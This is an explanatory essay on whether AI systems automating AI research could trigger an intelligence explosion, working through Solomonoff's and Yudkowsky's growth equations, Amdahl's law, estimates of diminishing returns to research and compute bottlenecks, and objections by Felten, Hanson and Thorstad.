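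The speed of moving data also limits AI chips. To produce each word or piece of a word, a chip running a standard language model has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. If the model has 70 billion one-byte parameters, an H100 chip can read them all about 48 times a second, although it could do the arithmetic about 14,000 times a second. Most of the chip's computing power therefore sits idle unless it answers many users at once. The fast memory that eases this bottleneck comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so the supply of AI chips depends on how quickly those companies can expand production.

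Cost is the firmest limit on growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that one 1.1-gigawatt data centre cost about $35 billion. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, it will reach $150 billion after four years and exceed the world's annual economic output within ten. The computing power used in the largest runs is also growing by a factor of 5 a year, while the supply of AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.5. At these rates, a run that used 2% of the world's AI chips today would need all of them in under six years.

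Epoch AI expects the trends to continue through 2030, so these limits may not constrain growth right away. But much of the recent progress has come from rising spending, which can't keep rising this way for decades. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at 49% a year, the next 10,000-fold increase in training computation would take about 23 years, compared with about six for the last one. To get there sooner without more money, chips or the methods that run on them would have to improve faster.

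## What happens when computers do the research on better computers?

Chips and methods might improve faster if computers did the research, because better computers would do more research, which would lead to still better computers. Solomonoff turned this loop into equations in 1985, and Yudkowsky published a simpler version in 1996. In both, computing power becomes infinite on a calculable date.

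### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff followed two quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It starts at 1, when the community is entirely human. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The number of people stays the same, so the community grows only when somebody buys machines:

dc/dt = R·x

Here R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. R = 1 means a year's spending, at starting prices, buys enough machines to match the whole human research community. As computers get cheaper, the same money buys more artificial researchers.

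The second equation describes what the researchers achieve:

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The left-hand side is the growth rate of x. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years, which was roughly the trend at the time. That makes A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. The equation implies that every doubling of x takes the same amount of research. We can call this claim "Solomonoff's law", although Solomonoff didn't name it.

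To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A·c·x and multiply both sides by R. Since R·x is dc/dt, this gives R·dx/dt = A·c·dc/dt. Integrating from the start gives R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2, and replacing R·x with dc/dt once more gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, the c² term is much larger than the others, and the equation is close to dc/dt = (A/2)c². This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, so c becomes infinite in finite time. The time left until then is about 2/(A·c), which is a little over a year when c is 10 and six weeks when c is 100.

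The exact date of the infinity is

T = (2/A) · arctan(√k)/√k, where k = 2R/A − 1.

If R is below A/2, k is negative and a logarithm replaces the arctangent. Solomonoff's figures are slightly higher than the formula's, perhaps because he used a rough numerical method.

| Spending, R | Years to infinity (Solomonoff) | Years to infinity (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
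| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Most of the growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years, 3.8 times after eight and 12 times after ten. It reaches 100 times about six weeks before the infinity. By then a dollar buys 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, and that amount is doubling every two weeks.

Solomonoff expected the equations to fail before that. He thought the second was the weak point, because computing had kept getting cheaper only through radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He asked readers to imagine this as a century of inventions, from cars and aeroplanes to lasers and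 digital computers, arriving in a single year.

### Yudkowsky's faster designers

Yudkowsky's designers are computers as capable as people, and they move to each new generation of computers as soon as they have designed it. Each doubling takes them two years of their own working time, which gives the series described earlier:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The designers would finish sooner if they could use each small improvement immediately. Let s be their speed, starting at 1. In one calendar year they do s years of work, so the growth rate of s is (ln 2/2)·s, and

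ds/dt = (ln 2/2)·s².

This reaches infinity after 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both end up with growth proportional to a square, but Solomonoff adds researchers, each of whom has to be paid for, while Yudkowsky speeds up the same designers and assumes the new computers cost them nothing. Ten thousand extra researchers can divide up a large job, but they may not shorten a proof in which every step depends on the one before. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster could finish that proof in a thousandth of the time, but would still wait just as long for a test chip to arrive.

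Neither version shows how the change would look from the outside as it began. Moravec worked on a model that does, which Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes along with many others. In it, people and computers both contribute to progress. If V is the computers' contribution as a multiple of the people's, and people alone would double computing power every τ years, then

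dV/dt = (ln 2/τ)(V + V²).

When V is small, this is ordinary exponential growth. When computers contribute as much as people, the model reaches infinity exactly τ later. If τ is two years and computers contribute 1% as much as people, progress is only 1% faster than with people alone, yet the model reaches infinity in just over 13 years. So the lack of visible acceleration today would be weak evidence against this model.

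Yudkowsky soon qualified his scenario in a post to a futurist mailing list, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), calling it an illustration of positive feedback and saying that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still considered it a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computers and any improvement in the quality of thought. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, in which case it set no lower limit on growth. Hanson was right about this, because leaving out some things that would speed up progress doesn't make an estimate cautious if it also leaves out things that would slow progress down.

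### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff listed seven milestones, the first of which had already passed.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's estimate | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Modern AI research begins | 1956 | The Dartmouth summer study group met that year |
| B. A general theory of problem solving | Probably 1987–2010, possibly as late as 2035 | AIXI is one on paper, but no computer can run it |
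| C. A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5–10 years after B | AI systems do much of the programming at AI companies |
| D. A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5–10 years after B | Language models come close |
| E. A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D | Reached for some tasks |
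| F. A machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | Not reached |
| G. A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the model's starting point | Not reached |

Solomonoff thought B was the most important bottleneck. Hutter's AIXI, which built partly on Solomonoff's own theory of prediction, appeared within the period he had thought likely for B. But Solomonoff wanted a theory that included ways of running it on real computers, and engineers built language models without such a theory. He correctly predicted that machines would have to learn English from context, as people do, because programming in every shade of meaning by hand would be too arduous.

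The evidence on E is mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

In an example with dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, that cost would fall about a thousandfold, to $100 million, by 2025. He started the model in that year. Spending $10 million a year gives R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036.

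Solomonoff's forecast of $10,000 for the hardware of one brain has held up well. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was probably enough for a brain, and at the average price of AI chips in late 2025, that much computing power cost about $11,000. The match is partly luck, since estimates of the brain's computing power vary so much. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that his 1985 price might have been 3 to 10 times too low.

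The forecast of $10 million a year was far too low. By the same estimate of the brain's computing power, the Colossus 2 data centre is equivalent to 1.5 million brains, or 150 times Solomonoff's community of 10,000. If someone bought that much computing power every year at today's prices, R would be 150, and his equation would reach infinity in about five months.

This hasn't happened because the hardware arrived before the software. Sandberg points out that the model applies only once machines have near-human ability, however cheap chips are. Solomonoff expected a decade between milestones E and F because he thought the machines would be expensive to duplicate. That decade may now shrink to almost nothing. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as they do today, a single leading company could run the equivalent of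 at least millions of top researchers.

### Does every doubling take the same amount of work?

The history of the chip industry is hard to reconcile with Solomonoff's law. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, objected that doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware. He had no figures, but the number had certainly grown a great deal. Under Solomonoff's second equation, making the community ten times larger should cut a four-year doubling time to less than five months. Hanson also doubted that many people assigned to computer research in 1700 would have achieved much, which suggests that progress depends on what other technologies exist.

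Other members of the mailing list argued that computers had been helping to design computers for years. William Kitchen (1996) mentioned software that lays out circuits, checks them against design rules and simulates how they will behave. Even with better tools and more designers, the doubling time had stayed about the same. He expected intelligent machines to shorten it once, after which it would be constant again. Damien Sullivan (1998) made a similar point about the software that lays out and tests chips, and saw no reason for growth to become explosive.

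The argument from tools is weaker than the argument from numbers of people. A program that draws circuits speeds up one part of a designer's job but not the rest. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined restricting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall to its 1998 level. Evidently the speed of their computers wasn't their main limit, but that would change if the computers were doing the engineers' thinking.

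But the c in Solomonoff's equation stands for a larger community of people, so he can't answer Hanson by saying that people are different. Later doublings seem to have taken more research than earlier ones. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, Yudkowsky's designers would need two years every time, and growth would be only exponential.

### Can thinking speed up everything else?

Even if each doubling takes the same amount of research, some of that research isn't thinking. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the general problem in 1967. Suppose that a share p of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't go any faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

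1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the total speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. The table shows this speedup for three values of p.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 10× faster | 100× faster | 1,000× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 1.98× | 1.998× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

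Amdahl's law limits how much Yudkowsky's series can speed up. Suppose the first two-year doubling takes 18 months of thinking and six months of making and testing chips, and faster designers shorten only the thinking. The second doubling then takes nine months plus six, the third takes four and a half plus six, and later ones approach six months each. Ten doublings take eight years, compared with 20 at the old rate and just under four if making and testing sped up as much as thinking.

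The length of the delay matters far more than whether there is one. Any fixed delay, even a single day, removes the infinity. But a computer industry that doubled its performance every day would improve a thousandfold every ten days, and most people would call that a singularity in the loose sense.

An advanced chip typically spends three months or more in the factory, and Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. If each doubling of computing per dollar needed only a new design for an existing factory, and the chips took three months to make, there could be at most four doublings a year. That would be 16-fold annual growth, compared with about 1.5-fold now. If each doubling needed a new factory that took two years to build, computing per dollar would double at most every two years, which is slower than the present rate. Past improvement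 has come from both new designs and new factories, as it did for Nvidia's chips between 2016 and 2025.

Engineers can shorten the wait by simulating a chip before making it and by testing many designs at once. They can also improve the software and keep the same chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on an intelligence explosion driven by software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately. But a large training run can take three months or more, and experiments on new training methods need computing power that the researchers may not have. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could train the same model further instead of starting again, or find methods that need less training, but they don't know how much either would help.

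Some of the remaining work may be work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit on research when machines do a share α of the tasks with unlimited computing power:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ = 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's limit. With machines doing 90% of the tasks, research could then be at most 10 times as productive as with people alone. If σ = 0.5, it could be at most 100 times as productive.

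So it matters a lot whether plentiful machine work can partly replace scarce human work. For example, a research group with few people who can judge which experiments to run might make up for this by running more experiments. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would hold back the rest. The limit disappears only when α reaches 1, so the last few per cent of the work could matter more than all the earlier automation.

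### Who keeps paying?

In Solomonoff's model, spending doesn't have to rise, because a constant budget buys more as prices fall. The recent growth in training runs, by contrast, has depended mostly on companies spending more each year. A smaller budget only postpones the model's infinity. Cutting R from 1 to 0.01 moves it from 4.6 years away to 21.5, and each further tenfold cut adds roughly 13 years, which is how long prices would take to fall tenfold at the old rate.

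If the buying stopped, the community would stay at the size it had reached. Computing per dollar would keep improving, but only exponentially. For example, a community three times its original size would double x every 16 months forever.

The equations also omit most costs. Solomonoff's machines never wear out and use no electricity, and his researchers need no laboratories. He also assumed that a dollar can always buy x, however large x becomes. When c reaches 100 in his example with dates, the same $10 million a year buys machines equivalent to almost nine million new researchers a year. Someone would have to build those machines, and new generations of chips have tended to need more expensive factories.

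Rapid progress can discourage buyers. If chips got twice as good every two weeks, a company would have a reason to put off every purchase. It might still buy if it were racing a rival or if the machines paid for themselves within days. Continued investment therefore depends on how quickly the research earns money, which neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky modelled.

### Felten's objection to faster-than-exponential growth

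Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten rejected the idea of a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first in a series of 2018 posts on a Princeton blog. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect one, and wrote that almost nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. He added that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

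The last point is correct, and the difference between the two cases can be tiny. Sandberg gives two equations based on Moravec's work. X grows double exponentially but stays finite at every date if its growth rate is 1 + ln X, and it becomes infinite in finite time if the rate is 1 + (ln X)².

Felten's other two claims are harder to defend. Solomonoff's equations give a theoretical reason to expect a singularity, though they rest on doubtful assumptions. Sandberg found that growth models tend to reach infinity whenever knowledge helps enough in producing more knowledge. Some economists choose equations that rule this out because they consider infinite knowledge impossible. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the present well even if it fails later.

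The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment under Felten's post that population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. This faster-than-exponential growth went on for a very long time, but it has since stopped.

In his second post, Felten wrote as if he had ruled out faster-than-exponential growth, when he had only given reasons to doubt it. He then argued that even exponential growth might be too much to expect. Computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while the hardware and the algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess in this respect, a machine's intelligence I might grow at a rate proportional to log I. After a time T, it would then be roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion.

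The chess example depends on the rating scale. A lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. When a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Felten's comparison is also a poor fit for the history of chips. If chip design had the returns he describes, exponential growth in designers and design software would have produced linear gains in computing power, but he says himself that computing power grew by 60% a year for about fifty years.

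Felten's stronger argument is that people who predict an explosion have to show that the feedback is strong enough. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky assumed that it was. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, and thought it more useful to ask whether the economy still has room to grow by 10% or 100% a year.

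## Do diminishing returns stop the acceleration?

Felten asked people who predict an explosion to show that the feedback is strong enough. Economists who study research have a model that gives an exact threshold for how strong it must be. The model accounts for how researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work.

### How much harder can ideas get?

Let A be the level of a technology, such as computing power per dollar, and S the research effort that goes into improving it. In the model, the growth rate of A is

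(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the general pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. Solomonoff's law is the case β = 0.

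With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slow down. But suppose that machines do all the research, and that doubling A doubles the amount of research they do. Then S is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β

is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of A lets the machines do twice as much work in a year, so if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, it arrives sooner.

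The table follows three values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 4× | 2× | 1.4× |
| Time for the second doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 8.5 months |
| Time for the third | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Time for the fifth | 16 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 1,023 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

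With r = 2, A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years, even though each doubling takes 41% more work than the last. So in this model, diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, or even a strict singularity, unless they are steep enough to push r below 1.

How quickly growth speeds up depends on the difference λ − β, which is the B of the hyperbolic equation described earlier. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the difference is 0.39. Each doubling then takes about 24% less time than the one before, and the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after about 8.5 doublings. The first nine doublings together take less than four times as long as the first.

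### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the most influential measurements of diminishing returns. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Under Solomonoff's law, research productivity would stay constant.

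For Moore's law, Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or 35% annual growth in continuous terms. Research effort rose 18-fold while that growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor depends on which spending they count. Their 2017 working paper gives 8 for the narrowest measure of the whole industry and 26 for the broadest.

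They found that research productivity had declined almost everywhere else too. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet the economy's productivity growth has slowed slightly, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. There were a few exceptions, such as cancer research, which became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less so.

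Critics of the singularity cite the factor of 18, but advocates can calculate a more encouraging number from the same data. In the model, when A grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips that is 35/6.8, or about 5. Research productivity fell so fast in this industry because companies increased their research so fast. Bloom and colleagues note that chips show the mildest diminishing returns of the cases they compare. The table gives some of their values of β, which assume λ = 1, and the r that each implies.

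| What is improving | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of companies that do research | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

With β = 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last. This would hardly change Yudkowsky's story of the faster designers. Each of their doublings would take 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four.

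The low values in the table matter less than they might seem to. Corn yields can't start a feedback loop, because doubling them doesn't double the number of plant breeders. The figure for the whole economy is a bigger problem for advocates, because a growing computer industry also needs mines, power stations and factories.

There are also good reasons to think 5 is too high. Chip designers benefited from discoveries in physics and materials science that other people paid for. The method also converts all spending into researchers at the going wage, so it misses how much more computing the same money bought in 2014 than in 1971. If computing made up a fifth of the industry's research effort, for example, total effort grew by about 14% a year, and r was about 2.5. The data also stop in 2014, around the time Moore's law slowed down. Still, the estimate would have to be five times too high before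 diminishing returns alone could stop the loop.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

Thorstad grants that machines could come close to human intelligence, but denies that there is good evidence that a long period of accelerating growth would follow and leave them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on advocates. Fast growth often slows, as world population growth did, so they have to show that AI will keep improving quickly over many orders of magnitude, not just that it is improving quickly now. This is a fair demand of the boldest predictions, such as one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. It is less fair to Chalmers, who meant "within decades" by "soon after". Thorstad calculates that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years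 to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an explosion, but Chalmers could accept that timetable.

Thorstad's next reason is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with machines would not help, he argues, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, not from who works on them. He cites the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, and adds that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

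But research effort compounds too. At the chip industry's β, ten doublings would cut research productivity by a factor of four while multiplying the machines' effort by 1,024, so progress would be 256 times faster. Thorstad's examples show that β is usually above zero, but his conclusion requires r to be below 1. A stronger argument would be that β will rise, because ideas need not get harder to find at a constant rate, and there could be few left to find.

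He also expects bottlenecks of the kind that Amdahl's law describes. He suggests that computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that these may be close to the best possible. This looks wrong for neural networks, at least. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

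Physical limits are a related worry. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. This is good evidence that transistor counts will stop growing, but it doesn't establish where machine intelligence would stop growing. Even if research ability doubled only ten more times, it would increase about a thousandfold.

His last reason is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear growth in performance. In 2022, Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. As with Felten's chess example, the result depends on the scale. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since done so. METR measures task length by how long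 skilled people take to do the tasks that a system can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. A sceptic could reply that task length is no more natural a scale than a chess rating. Both sides therefore need a measure of how much useful research the machine does, because that is what feeds back into the loop.

Thorstad also argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't meet the burden of proof. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing and the computer covers a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability can't be the same thing. Chalmers says he can drop intelligence and speak only of design ability, but then the example doesn't help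 him, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a machine's intelligence rises equals the "optimization power" applied to improving it divided by the "recalcitrance" of the problem. These correspond roughly to S^λ and A^β in the economists' model. He expects recalcitrance to stay low for a long time, partly because the first simulated brain would be easy to improve and because programs could learn from larger collections of text. Thorstad finds both scenarios plausible but sees no reason to think that such gains would continue for long. He is right, because a list of possible improvements can't show that r is above 1.

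### One project or the whole economy?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centers on a similar threshold. Yudkowsky asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a machine gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases k new ones on average. If k is 0.5, one neutron leads to half a neutron, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If k is even slightly above 1, the reaction grows until something in the reactor changes. The first reactor, in 1942, reached a k of about 1.0006.

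*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) turns this comparison into a mathematical model that includes the delay between making a discovery and using it. In the model, self-amplifying improvement starts when gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty of research. This threshold need not match any particular level of intelligence, so a less clever machine could cross it even if one much cleverer than people fell short because its field was harder.

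Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are high came from human evolution. Our brains are three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's and use about a fifth of our energy. He argued that if each addition to the brain had helped much less than the one before, natural selection would have stopped favoring larger brains. This is a reasonable argument about brains up to our size. But our ancestors were also learning to pass on knowledge, so some of the benefit may have come from culture. And success at surviving and having children is a poor guide to how quickly research problems get harder.

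In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where they both wrote. They disagreed mostly about whether the feedback loop would run within one project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought that one project, possibly a small one, could improve its own AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that growth could become far faster, but he expected the economy to speed up as a whole. He thought that ability comes from a very large number of small improvements, and that any one project makes only a tiny share of those it uses and buys or copies the rest.

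If a project makes 1% of the improvements it depends on, doubling its own output speeds up its progress by only 1%. Feedback across the whole economy could therefore be well above the threshold even if feedback within each project were close to zero.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and on-screen editing and used its own inventions to make better ones. The team never pulled ahead of everyone else, and its ideas spread through the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse speeds up a small part of an engineer's work but does not change the engineer's brain. He argued that an AI that improved its own thinking would get better at everything it did, including improving itself.

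Events since then have partly supported both. The leading AI companies depend on text written by millions of people, on chips made by other firms and on ideas that rivals publish or copy, much as Hanson expected. But a few companies now do a large share of the world's AI research and use their own models to do it, so a figure like 1% is much too low for their software, though it may still be too high for their chips.

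Cunningham and colleagues describe another way the loop could speed up without much effect on the wider economy. AI systems might keep getting better at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change works, but improve much less at most other jobs. "Narrow" abilities would then accelerate, with little or no acceleration in the "broad" ones that determine economic growth.

### Could software do it alone?

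The fastest version of the loop would use only existing chips, since new chips take months to make and new factories take years. In this software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve the methods for training and running AI. A then stands for software efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a system, which fits the model's assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A.

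Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new ways of estimating r for software. Its estimate for computer vision, which has some of the best data, was about 1.4. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from evidence of this kind that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Their paper is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compared estimates of r for computer vision, language models and programs that learn by trial and error. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges were wide enough to include values below it.

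Cunningham and colleagues get a rough figure by dividing growth rates, which is also how the figure for chips comes about. Leading companies have roughly tripled their staff and their computing power for experiments every year. One common estimate is that the efficiency of training has also tripled every year, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

exactly at the threshold. But other estimates of progress in algorithms differ a lot. One study puts it at a factor of 2.5 a year for the first stage of training large models, while another puts it at 10 for all methods together. With the same growth in research effort, r would be 0.8 in one case and 2.1 in the other. On present data, nobody can tell whether diminishing returns would stop a software-only explosion.

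### Would the experiments run short?

Another problem with these estimates is that research effort includes computing power as well as people. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips available for this has been growing quickly. In a software-only explosion, the amount of thinking would multiply while the number of chips stayed the same.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, or σ. Bicycle frames and wheels have a σ of zero, because a spare frame is useless without wheels. Gas and electric heating have a high σ, because a house can use more of one and less of the other. The table shows how much research output would grow if thinking increased and computing power didn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

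| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000× | 2× | 100× | 2,550× |
| 1,000,000× | 2× | 1,000× | 250,500× |

If σ is below 1, output never passes a fixed limit, which in this example is twice the starting level. If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments almost entirely.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out that when σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is the familiar one that r exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider this implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

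When σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by the share of research output that is due to thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts this share at about 70%, because wages make up about 70% of American spending on research. An explosion then needs an r above 1.43, and the estimate for computer vision is just below that. AI companies spend relatively more on computers. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would raise the threshold for r to 3.

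To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing can easily replace researchers, the companies should have shifted strongly towards it, and they did. For each 1% fall in the relative price of computing, research computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. This makes σ about 2.6, so computing should not block the loop.

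Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of operations, because researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as their company's best ones. Those models have grown enormously, so the price of one such experiment has risen faster than pay, even though the price of each operation has fallen. With this change, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra thinking would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

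The two estimates come from the same 27 yearly observations. The weakest data are the figures for how much computing each company used for research. Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI that year is that experiments took 90% of the computing used for research and development, and final training runs only 10%. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but the estimates for a single year differ so much that there is little reason to trust that it did so for a decade. In September 2026, Whitfill and Wu joined Cunningham and others in describing their own findings as inconclusive.

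The answer depends mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't change their conclusions if the factor of a thousand is fixed. But AI systems might be better than people at designing and interpreting small experiments, in which case the factor would grow and the compute shortage would ease. However, some methods work only at a large scale, so even well-designed experiments on small models would miss them.

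Controlled experiments would give better evidence than past prices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

Even a shortage of computing power might only slow the loop down, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can push the total feedback over the threshold when software alone falls short, although growth is then limited by factories again.

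### Before and after full automation

The argument so far assumes that machines do all the research. While people still do some of it, cheaper AI helps less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more AI research, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency brings research closer to the limit set by human labour, and capability raises that limit. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, halving the share that only people can do quadruples the limit. Companies already running millions of copies of a system might therefore gain less from running millions more than from a new system that could do some of the tasks that still require people.

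Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining its own acceleration today. On Epoch AI's index of AI ability, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if that doubling also doubles research effort, so each point has to add about 15%. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point currently adds about 9%, and that this figure is rising. They stress that the calculation is very rough.

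A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, just as a reactor with a k of 0.5 doubles the number of neutrons. At 9%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. If it stayed there and nothing else changed, progress would eventually settle at about 2.4 times the rate that growth in human staff and computing power would produce on their own.

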